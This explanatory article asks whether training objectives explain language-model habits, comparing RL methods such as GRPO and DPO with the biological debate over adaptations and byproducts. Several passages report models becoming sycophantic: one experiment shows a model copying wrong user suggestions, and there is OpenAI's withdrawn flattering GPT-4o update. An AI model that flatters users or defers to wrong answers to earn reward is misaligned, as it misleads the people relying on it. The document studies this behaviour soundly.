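# Whether a training objective explains AI behaviour: rewarded traits and byproducts

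## How training works and what it measures

A training objective is the quantity that developers try to improve when they train an AI model, such as the error in its predictions or a score for its answers. Software computes this quantity on a batch of examples, adjusts the model slightly to improve the quantity, and repeats the cycle many times. A habit of the finished model, such as writing at length, may have developed because it improved the score. It may also be a byproduct, in the sense used in evolutionary biology, that developed because it accompanied something else that improved the score. A developer who wants to remove the habit needs to know how it arose, because fixing a flaw in the score will do little about a habit that never improved the score.

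### Parameters and next-word prediction

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training can change. No programmer chooses their values, and a model can have billions of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, documents a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

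The training software uses calculus to work out whether a tiny increase in each parameter would raise or lower the objective, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that improves it. The model uses the same parameters for all texts, so a change prompted by one text also slightly alters what the model writes in response to others, and can affect behaviours other than the one that prompted it.

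Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x is a text from the training corpus, and the probability is the one the model gave to the actual next token. The logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes lower the total sharply. The formula does not measure truth or usefulness, so predicting a widely repeated falsehood raises the total just as predicting a fact does.

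This sum is a *measured objective*, a quantity that the software computes during training and uses to update the model. An *intended objective* is what the developers want the model to do, whether or not anyone can measure it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the gap between the two in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, an early OpenAI paper on turning a text predictor into an assistant. They argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

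### Demonstrations, preferences and checkers

Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap by changing the data. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but it now trains on prompts paired with good responses, and the objective counts only the response tokens. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to help write such demonstrations and trained on about 13,000 prompts. This method trains the model to imitate the demonstrations without distinguishing their substance from their mannerisms.

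Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to fine-tune models with less computing power. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only small matrices added alongside them. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used LoRA to train about 4.4 million added parameters on a model with roughly half a billion.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating demonstrations, something scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues took the score from a reward model, a second network trained on contractors' rankings of different answers to about 33,000 prompts. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model returns a number that estimates how much the contractors would like the answer. Contractors preferred the resulting assistant's answers to those of the original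 GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. But the measured objective was one network's estimate of a particular group's preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues distinguished those preferences from any broader notion of human values.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also starts from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but trains the model on them without a reward model. Ettinger and colleagues show that the form of the objective can matter a lot. They used a strong model's answers as the preferred ones and a much weaker model's as the rejected ones. Their model initially averaged 70.3 across a set of benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the strong answers alone lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The same DPO run lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2. A strong model's answers differ from a weak model's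 in many ways, and the pairs do not mark which differences the developers care about.

When a program can check the answer, developers can train a model without human preferences. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as replacing the reward model with a fixed, rule-based check. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose this method because every prompt in their reinforcement data allowed an unambiguous check, and because, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), noise from a reward model could have dominated the updates. The maths checker for Olmo 3 is typical. It tidies the format of the model's final answer, compares it with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0, regardless of what the rest of the response contains.

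### One step of group-relative reinforcement

Olmo 3 and Mellum 2 were both trained with variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step of GRPO shows how a score changes a model's behaviour.

Take a single maths question. The model writes a group of answers to it, eight in the experiments of Soubki and colleagues and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. The answers differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. Suppose that three of eight are correct: the average reward is then 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. The software converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

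$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which comes to +1.29 for each correct answer and −0.77 for each wrong one. It then changes the parameters so as to lower a loss. In the simple version that Soubki and colleagues used for their arithmetic experiment, the loss for one question is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where the last factor contains the probability that the model gives to the whole answer $y_i$ to question x. Lowering the loss pushes up the probability of answers with a positive advantage and pushes down the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

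*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises that an answer's advantage depends on its value relative to other answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers in the group are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65, about twice what it would be if two others were also correct. Ettinger and colleagues considered this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions a bias and left out the division by the standard deviation.

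Which tokens receive the advantage matters most for explaining behaviour. In the standard version of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. In the table's invented group of eight answers, a friendly opening line in a correct answer therefore gets +1.29, as does the multiplication that made the answer correct.

| Answer | Correct | Opens by praising the user | Words | Advantage |
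|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 120 | +1.29 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 95 | +1.29 |
| 3 | yes | no | 140 | +1.29 |
| 4 | no | yes | 60 | −0.77 |
| 5 | no | no | 45 | −0.77 |
| 6 | no | no | 70 | −0.77 |
| 7 | no | no | 50 | −0.77 |
| 8 | no | no | 80 | −0.77 |

The checker did not score praise or length. Yet the advantages of the three answers that open with praise add up to +1.81, and those of the other five add up to −1.81. The correct answers are also about twice as long as the wrong ones. An update on this group will tend to make the model more accurate, more flattering and wordier. In one group of eight answers, this pattern can easily be chance, and the next question may reverse it. A trend will last only if praise and correctness occur together across many questions.

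Scoring smaller pieces helps only partly. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, which ties credit more closely to the steps that deserve it. But each step also has a length and a tone, so rewarding a correct step can reinforce those too.

### Traits and their levels

Praise, length and correctness are all examples of a *trait*: any property of a model's outputs or internal activity that someone can score. Soubki and colleagues make this exact with a scoring function s(x, a), which assigns a number to a prompt x and an answer a. The trait level at training step t is the average score over the answers that the model gives at that step,

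$$T_t = \mathbb{E}[s(x, a)]$$

Researchers can track a trait's level throughout training, whether or not the reward is related to it. The level rises when training makes answers that show the trait more likely on balance. Soubki and colleagues express this relation as a covariance.

Some traits are inside the network and harder to score. For these, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into many separately readable features, only a few of which are active at a time. Soubki and colleagues used one with 32,768 features, at most 100 of which are active at any token.

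### A flattering model and two explanations

Suppose developers train a model with a reward for correct answers only, then find that it flatters users more than before. In an *objective-based* explanation, which some writers call adaptationist, flattery itself raised the score. Perhaps the checker did not work as the developers believed, and gave answers higher marks for being flattering. In a byproduct explanation, flattery was more common in answers that were correct for other reasons, but did not itself affect the score.

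The two explanations predict different results if the developers make flattery and correctness independent, so that a flattering answer in training is as likely to be correct as a plain one. Flattery should keep increasing if it directly raises the score, but if it was rewarded only because it accompanied correct answers, the increase should stop, at least on questions like those in training.

A halt is harder to interpret than a continued rise, though. Flattery might have helped the model reach correct answers and so improved the measured objective. In that case, making flattery and correctness independent would also stop flattery from increasing.

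The main experiment of Soubki and colleagues has this problem. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions with four options, each with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only the correct option. They varied how often the suggestion was right across training runs. They measured sycophancy, meaning deference to the user's suggestion, by replacing one wrong suggestion with another and recording whether the model's answer changed to match. By the end of training, models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. When the suggestions had been right 25 per cent of the time, changing them had almost no effect, as in runs trained without suggestions.

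With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a random pick, so this condition makes agreement and correctness independent. Soubki and colleagues accurately present the deference as a trait that the reward did not explicitly target, but it is a poor example of a byproduct. When suggestions are right 90 per cent of the time, a model that always copies them earns 90 per cent of the available reward without doing any arithmetic, so an explanation based on the training objective fits the deference well.

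### More than one objective

A deployed model has usually been trained on several objectives, so speaking of "the objective" is a simplification. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and added a stage for long documents. They then trained the version that reasons before it answers with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. Each stage started from the previous stage's parameters.

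The reinforcement stage combined several measures. The checker described above graded mathematical answers, programs had to pass test cases, and responses to precise instructions had to satisfy every stated constraint. In general chat, which supplied about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts, another language model scored the quality of each response from 0 to 1. If Olmo 3 flattered its users, the habit could have come from the pretraining text, the demonstrations, the preferred answers or the judge, possibly with no contribution from the maths checker.

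The reward is only part of the measured objective within a stage. The original GRPO objective includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which Ettinger and colleagues removed. They also changed how the loss averages over tokens, because averaging within each answer introduces a length bias. A developer who looked only at the checker would miss the effect of this averaging on how much the model writes.

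In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and then withdrew the update because the model had become excessively flattering. In its post *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial but that they may together have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the new ratings can account for only part of the flattery, and the rest arose because an older signal that still discouraged it carried less weight.

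## Adaptations and byproducts in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists have long argued over how to tell traits that spread because they helped organisms from traits that spread only as byproducts. Natural selection happens when organisms differ, pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. An adaptation is a trait that this process built up because it helped the organisms that had it survive or reproduce. Training a model also keeps what succeeds, so explaining a model's habit by its training objective is like claiming that an animal's trait is an adaptation, and it can go wrong in some of the same ways.

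### Williams's rule and the spandrels of San Marco

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George C. Williams called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only where necessary. Williams himself explained a great deal by selection, but he put the burden of proof on anyone who claims a trait is an adaptation. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) reads much of Williams's book as an attempt to stop overuse of the concept, especially in explanations that appeal to the good of a group.

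The American biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that their colleagues habitually assumed traits were adaptations. Their opening example was the cathedral of St Mark in Venice, whose central dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher. Mounting a dome on rounded arches always creates spandrels, and the mosaicists decorated a space that was already there, though the figures fit it so well that a visitor might think the builders had shaped it for them.

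In "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm", Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of reversing cause and effect, like Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thinks that noses exist to carry spectacles. A Panglossian biologist splits an organism into separate traits and finds a purpose for each. If a trait looks badly designed, the biologist calls it a compromise with other useful traits. Splitting an organism into traits can itself mislead. The human chin, for example, looks like a part that needs a purpose, but it results from the way two regions of the jaw grow.

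Gould and Lewontin objected most to weak testing. In a study of mountain bluebirds, David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and were aggressive towards their mates, but the aggression faded in the later trials. Barash inferred that males guard against infidelity when it could still reduce their number of offspring. But by the later trials each male had already seen the dummy, and may have learned that it was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing other males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. A second team repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and saw no aggression towards mates at any stage. They suggested that this was because replacement females were scarcer in that species. Gould and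 Lewontin questioned the value of a theory that "cannot fail in careful study".

Gould and Lewontin also separated a trait's present use from its origin. A museum label in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help itself up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin did not doubt that the animal used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, so biologists need to explain why they shrank. The shrinkage may have accompanied the enlargement of the head and hind legs. A byproduct explanation like this needs evidence just as an adaptive one does, and they pointed out that biologists can test it by measuring how the sizes of body parts vary together.

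In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the architectural example. He argued that the builders could have filled the corners under the dome in several ways and chose this one largely for its looks. If so, some space there was unavoidable, but the builders could choose its shape. The objection barely weakens the biological argument, but it shows that calling a trait unavoidable is a claim about the alternatives, which have to be checked.

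### Three kinds of adaptationism

Gould and Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. Godfrey-Smith distinguished three claims under that name and argued that evidence against one may not count against the others.

*Empirical adaptationism* holds that selection is so powerful, and the variation it acts on so unconstrained, that selection alone largely predicts what traits organisms have. To test this, Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed in 1994 comparing a model of a trait that includes only selection with a fuller model that adds other factors, such as mutation, migration and genetic drift (random change in how common a gene variant is). If the fuller model predicts the trait much better, selection alone does not explain it. If that happens for most traits, empirical adaptationism is false.

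Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected that this contest favours selection because it leaves out models containing only drift, which might predict the trait equally well. Godfrey-Smith therefore suggested adding a contest between models of similar complexity, some describing selection in detail and others describing drift or development. He also suggested comparing species. If an animal resembles a distant relative with a similar way of life more than a close relative with a different one, selection has outweighed ancestry.

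*Explanatory adaptationism* holds that explaining the apparent design of organisms is the most important problem in biology, and that selection explains it. This could be true even if selection were rare. Godfrey-Smith counted Richard Dawkins as an explanatory adaptationist because of his relaxed attitude to Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which attributes most molecular genetic variation to mutation and drift. Dawkins could accept the theory because drift does not compete with selection as an explanation of organs like the eye.

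Finding another process that produces complex, well-fitted organs would refute the second half of the claim. The first half is harder to test because it ranks questions by importance. Kimura objected to the ranking and thought a true account of neutral genes had scientific value whether or not those genes contributed to adaptation. Godfrey-Smith concluded that apparent design is especially important, mainly because explaining it answers the old argument that organisms must have had a designer. He regarded this as a philosophical reason, which doesn't make selection a stronger cause in actual populations.

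*Methodological adaptationism* is the advice to look for adaptation first. A poor record of results would count against it, as would evidence that it encourages bad habits like those in the bluebird studies. The advice can be sound even if many traits are not adaptations. For example, if a biologist works out the best form for a wing and the real wing differs, the difference is a clue to some constraint that would otherwise be hard to detect.

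The biologist Ernst Mayr defended adaptationist thinking on the modest ground that asking what an organ does had driven progress in physiology for centuries. Dennett went much further: "Adaptationist thinking is not optional; it is the heart and soul of evolutionary biology." He argued that biologists who dismissed a feature as bad design had repeatedly found that they had missed its function. Godfrey-Smith thought it rash to call any scientific approach unavoidable. Immanuel Kant, for example, declared in 1790 that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design, and Darwin proved him wrong less than seventy years later.

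Dennett's argument relies on cases in which someone eventually found a function and leaves out those in which the search failed. Gould and Lewontin recount one such failure. The philosopher Herbert Spencer reasoned that the ridges of a fingerprint protect the openings of the sweat glands beside them. Francis Galton, who studied fingerprints, replied that the openings lie along the tops of the ridges. Spencer's guess could at least be checked. Guessing at purposes does little harm if biologists treat such a failure as evidence that the trait may have no purpose, rather than just moving on to the next guess.

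In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick agrees that the empirical, explanatory and methodological claims are logically independent, but argues that the explanatory claim is needed to justify the other two. Suppose that a species lives in several partly separate groups. In one group, drift carries the animals through a stage of lower fitness that selection would have prevented. Selection then improves the new trait, and migrants spread it to the other groups. A single well-mixed population that already contained the same variant would end up with the same trait, so a model containing only selection predicts both outcomes correctly. In the divided species, however, the trait would not have been available without drift.

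The selection model explains why a trait prevailed over the other variants present, but not why the trait was present at all. Someone who still says that selection explains the trait has decided that the first question matters more, and for Novick that decision is explanatory adaptationism. Similarly, looking for adaptations first is the best method for studying evolution only if adaptations are what most needs studying.

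Novick openly calls this a "No True Scotsman" argument, because it doesn't count a claim as adaptationism if the claim is too weak to exclude rival views. The argument doesn't refute these weaker claims, and they are the useful ones for trained models. A reward may explain why a model came to prefer flattering answers over the plain ones it also wrote during training, but it cannot explain why the model could write flattering answers in the first place. Explaining that requires an account of the pretraining text and the demonstrations.

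### Selection of objects and selection for properties

Sober illustrated the distinction between adaptations and byproducts with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). *From Toys to Games*, a later paper on how philosophers picture natural selection, describes the toy as a stack of four platforms with holes that are widest at the top and narrowest at the base. It holds balls of different sizes and colours. Shaking the toy sorts the balls, and only the smallest reach the bottom.

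Suppose a sieve lets only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and that those balls are all green and no others are. There has then been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness only, because the balls got through by being small. "Selection of" refers to the objects that end up in the chosen group, and "selection for" refers to the properties that caused them to be chosen.

Watching the toy at work cannot separate the two properties. Among the balls inside,

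$$P(\text{bottom} \mid \text{green}) = P(\text{bottom} \mid \text{small}) = 1$$

so colour predicts success as well as size does. The difference appears when someone changes one property and leaves the other alone. Writing do(·) for a property that an experimenter imposes on every ball,

$$P(\text{bottom} \mid do(\text{green})) = P(\text{bottom}), \qquad P(\text{bottom} \mid do(\text{small})) = 1$$

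Painting all the balls green sends no more of them to the bottom than before, whereas shrinking them all sends every one there.

Organisms often have traits that are byproducts, like the colour of the green balls. One gene can affect several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy, and those traits then spread together even if only one of them helps the animal.

### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection could support the distinction between adaptations and byproducts. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (Harnad, 2009) summarises Fodor's reasoning before answering it. If an animal breeder's stock changes in two correlated traits, we can ask the breeder which one he wanted, but nature has no intentions to ask about. When two traits always occur together, both increase, and in Fodor's view nothing about natural selection itself makes one of them the trait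 selected for. He raised the same problem for animal learning. A trainer who rewards an animal for choosing a green triangle cannot tell from its success whether the animal has learned to choose green things, triangles, or only things that are both.

Fodor discussed a version of Sober's toy in which the round marbles are all red and pass through round holes, while the square marbles are another colour and do not. He granted the strong intuition that the toy sorts for shape, and that a green round marble would have passed through if there had been one. But he thought this might be true only because of a very local law about this particular filter. According to Harnad, Fodor wanted something like a law of physics, which would also hold for cases that never arose, and thought that Darwin's theory contained no such law.

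Sober's definition suggests a reply to the objection that selection cannot distinguish correlated traits without a mind, because "selection for" is a claim about causes. The holes in his sorting toy stop large balls regardless of anyone's intentions. Harnad adds that separating correlated causes is ordinary experimental work. If fast foxes also have smooth tails and leave more young, a biologist can alter one trait without the other and see which affects the number of young. Similarly, a trainer who has rewarded an animal for choosing green triangles can offer it green squares and red triangles to test whether it responds to colour or shape.

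Harnad concedes to Fodor that the principle of natural selection is close to a tautology and does not predict which trait will help which animal. He thinks it is useful as a guide to what biologists should investigate. He also doubts that asking a breeder which trait he selected for settles much, because a breeder who sincerely reports choosing dogs for their curly tails may also have favoured larger tails without noticing. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer him dogs in which the two traits don't go together and watch which ones he picks.

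That answer works where someone can do the experiment. Tyrannosaurs are extinct, so nobody can test the effect of lengthening their front legs. Some properties are also hard to separate even in principle. The width and volume of a solid ball always change together, so no collection of balls, however varied in colour, would show whether the toy sorts by width or by volume. An experimenter would have to drop in a long thin rod, which can have the volume of a large ball and still fit through a small hole. Fodor was right that a record of what survived cannot settle such a case, but this does not show that there was no cause.

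### A selector that accepts queries

In AI training, a reward function takes the place of the breeder, and developers can usually submit any answer to it and see the score. Biologists have no equivalent way to get a fox's expected number of descendants from a description of the fox. To learn whether a trait helps, they have to alter real animals and wait while the animals live and breed, in an environment that may differ from the one in which the trait evolved.

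A developer with access to the reward function can score a flattering answer with and without the flattery. The maths checker for Olmo 3 would give both versions the same score, but a reward model might not. Developers can also score combinations that never occurred in training, such as a rude correct answer, which makes the perfectly correlated traits Fodor describes much less of an obstacle.

Asking the developers what they wanted would reveal only the intended objective. As with Harnad's breeder, what they sincerely say they select for can differ from what they actually select. Here the reward function determines what is selected, so the selection can be inspected.

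A query still shows only whether a trait changes the score of a finished answer, not whether the trait helped the model reach that answer, as writing out intermediate steps might. It also leaves out the rest of the training loss and the objectives of earlier training stages. A later section discusses how far experiments on models can close these gaps.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. Soubki and colleagues retell the standard account from his colleague Lyudmila Trut, in which Belyaev selected only for tameness, yet within a few generations some foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails, and shorter, wider snouts. On this account the foxes are a textbook case of correlated traits, where selecting for one trait also changes others.

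In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the standard account of Belyaev's fox experiment, which attributes certain traits to selection for tameness. They traced his foxes back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes long before the experiment. Farmed foxes already had some of these traits. They concluded that writers had overstated both the experiment's results and the idea that domesticated animals share a common set of such traits.

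If some of the ancestors were spotted, spots in later generations do not show that breeding for tameness produced them. Spots could still have become more common because they were linked to tameness, or by chance, which is more likely when a line starts from few animals. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many foxes in the original stock were spotted, and would need a comparison line bred from the same stock without regard to temperament. It would also help to know whether the breeders tended to keep the spotted cub when two cubs were equally tame.

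The challenge weakens the use of these foxes as proof that selection for one trait can create a whole set of others. It does not refute the general idea of correlated traits, for which biologists have better examples. A model's developer can make the same mistake by noticing a habit after reinforcement learning and attributing it to the reward, without checking how often the model showed the habit beforehand.

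### Widowbirds with longer tails

The male long-tailed widowbird, an African species, has tail feathers about half a metre long, while its wing measures only about 15 centimetres. Malte Andersson suspected that females preferred long tails. In an experiment published in 1982, he trimmed the tails of some males and glued the cut feathers to the tails of others. Males with lengthened tails had more success in mating.

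Harnad recommends this experiment for the fox. In nature, long-tailed males may also be healthier, so a female who mates with one might be responding to his health. Gluing on feathers lengthens the tail without changing the male's health. Since mating success rose, tail length itself made the difference, and by Sober's definition there was selection for it.

Soubki and colleagues nevertheless use the widowbird to introduce traits that spread without causing success. After reporting Andersson's result, they state that a long tail is correlated with fitness but does not cause it, and that a bird with an artificially lengthened tail will not have more surviving descendants. This could be consistent with Andersson's result, because they define fitness by surviving descendants rather than mating success, and a long tail might reduce a male's survival enough to offset the extra mates. But they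 also report that Andersson found no effect of tail length on other tasks related to survival, and that males with shortened tails did not hold their territories longer than males with lengthened ones. The evidence they cite suggests that selection favoured long tails directly, although their mathematics does not depend on this example.

Andersson showed that females in his population favoured longer tails at the time. Concluding that tails first grew long for this reason requires a further inference, which is plausible if females also had the preference in the past. Gould and Lewontin used their tyrannosaur example to identify the same kind of gap between a trait's current use and its origin.

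### Five kinds of byproduct

Gould and Lewontin ended their critique with a list of alternatives to direct adaptation, from pure chance to the reuse of old parts. A version of the list for trained models has five kinds of byproduct. The model examples illustrate what each kind would look like, but they are not established diagnoses.

Some traits are structural consequences of how a thing is built, as spandrels are of placing a dome on arches. Many clams have a pattern of diverging lines that probably results from how the shell grows. In some species the coloured version of the pattern is hidden while the clam is alive because it lives buried in sediment, so it is hard to argue that the colours have a function. Similarly, a model may have trouble counting the letters in a word because it reads text as tokens.

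Selection on one trait can also change a correlated trait. When breeders select mice for body size alone, brain size changes too, roughly in proportion to body size raised to the power 0.35, so doubling body size enlarges the brain by about 27 per cent. Similarly, rewarding a model for correct answers could make it praise users more if correct answers happened to contain more praise.

Chance can establish a trait that doesn't help its bearers, and it can remove one that does. Most new mutations vanish within a few generations, and even one that gives a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established. Chance can also decide between equally good solutions. On windy coasts in the Bahamas, the land snail *Cerion* has evolved white, thick, squat shells through twelve different combinations of growth patterns. Selection for a sturdy shell does not explain why the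 combination differs from one island to the next. Similarly, two AI models trained identically except for the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, could often begin their responses with different phrases.

Some traits are left over from an earlier stage. The human body is poorly suited to walking upright because much of its plan evolved in animals that walked on four legs. Similarly, a chatbot could keep a turn of phrase from web pages after reinforcement learning on mathematics because nothing in the later stage discouraged it. The phrase would be a byproduct only with respect to that later stage, because during pretraining the model scored better on its objective by producing the phrase where the web pages used it.

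A byproduct can later become useful. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word *exaptation* in 1982 for a feature that serves a purpose it did not evolve to serve. In the heart-shaped clam *Corculum cardissa*, the pattern of diverging lines consists of translucent triangles in an otherwise opaque shell, which let light reach algae living inside the clam. Most clams with the pattern have no such use for it, so letting in light cannot explain why the pattern exists. Similarly, a language model might first come to give long answers because correct answers tended to be long, and later use the extra length to check its working. Length would then help to earn reward, and researchers experimenting on the finished model would find that benefit without learning how the habit began.

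## The case for explaining behaviour by the objective

The case for explaining a model's behaviour by its training objective rests on three premises. The first is that training searches for parameters that improve the measured objective. The second is that the search is strong enough to find improvements and keep them. The third is that the model scores better on the objective with the trait in question than it would without it. If all three are true, the argument goes, the model has the trait because the trait improved its score.

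The argument is attractive because developers know the objective much better than they know the network. They can write the objective in a line of mathematics, but they cannot tell what billions of parameters do just by inspecting them. If the objective explains behaviour, they can use it to predict how a model will behave before testing it.

### Objections to the premises

Training adjusts a single set of parameters slightly with each batch, so the finished model depends on where training started and on the order of the examples. The word "search" wrongly suggests that training compares many complete models and keeps the best. A defender of the argument can reply that the objective still sets the direction of each step, and that many thousands of steps add up. This reply works well enough for a large, steady trend during training, but less well for small details of the finished model.

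The strength of the search is more doubtful. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already writes at least occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. Training made correct answers more frequent, but the model could already produce them.

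Pretraining can miss useful skills because they are rare. If a skill matters for a fraction f of the training tokens and lowers the loss on those tokens by δ, it lowers the average loss by only fδ. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted artificial tasks into pretraining text at controlled frequencies. One was modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Although all the models had the same objective, only the larger ones learned the tasks when they were rare.

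These limits depend on model size and the amount of training. In the study of 29 problems, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent when a run that seemed to have levelled off was restarted and trained for 2,000 more steps. Whether the search is strong enough therefore has to be judged separately for each trait.

People often assume without checking that a trait affects the objective. In the same reinforcement learning study, short training improved the score mostly by teaching the model to format its answers as required, so anyone who credited the early gains to better reasoning would have picked the wrong trait. But this premise is the easiest to check, because developers can query the reward function. For next-word prediction, they can sometimes work out on paper which traits should help.

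The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. The model may have had the trait before this training stage, as some of Belyaev's foxes may have had spots before the breeding began. Other traits might have improved the score just as much, in which case the objective does not explain why the model has this one.

### Predictions from next-word prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed account of language models based on their training objective. Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues called their approach teleological because it explains a system by the problem it developed to solve, and they compared it to adaptationist explanation in biology. They warned, citing Gould and Lewontin, that it would not explain every property of a model. They also set aside the later training stages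 because pretraining lasts much longer.

Their central prediction concerns tasks that have exactly one right answer, such as decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Write x for the coded message and y for a possible answer. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction is the y that maximises

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

where P(y) is how probable the answer is as ordinary text, and P(x | y) is how well it fits the coded message. For a cipher, P(x | y) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so P(y) should make no difference. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give wrong answers some weight too. Suppose that its estimate of the fit favours "if they don't code" over "if they don't come" by ten to one, but that the second phrase is a hundred times more common in text. The wrong phrase then wins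 by ten to one. McCoy and colleagues did not claim that the network performs this calculation, only that its behaviour should look as though it did.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. It varied the probability of the answer by using three sets of sentences: 100 from a news site, the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones of the same length, and the altered sentences with their words shuffled. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The coded versions of the three sets were about equally improbable as text, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the answers. On rot-13, a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. When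 reversing a list of words, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent if it was not.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. Among shift ciphers, a shift of 13 (rot-13) is common because puzzle forums use it to hide spoilers, and shifts of one and three are common because textbooks use them as examples. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on each of these three shifts and below 3 per cent on every other shift. It scored 82 per cent on a shift of one and 76 per cent on a shift of three, but 2 per cent on a shift of two, which is hard to explain by difficulty.

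The theory even predicted particular mistakes. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of a coded sentence to make it odd, both models restored the usual word more often than they decoded the sentence correctly. For example, GPT-4 decoded "their owl" as "their own".

The percentages are dated, since they describe models from mid-2023 that mostly had to answer without showing any working. The explanation also depends on training having failed to teach GPT-4 the cipher exactly. If it had succeeded, the probability of the answer would have had no effect on the model's accuracy. Because it failed, favouring common text was a good way to reduce prediction error. The objective therefore explains the mistakes only in combination with how rarely ciphers appear in the training data and how much a network can learn from a few examples.

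### Later tests on models that reason

The effect persisted when GPT-4 worked through the cipher letter by letter. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested this with seven-letter words and all 25 possible shifts. Working letter by letter raised average accuracy to 32 per cent, from near zero on most shifts, but accuracy still ranged from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the answer was. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

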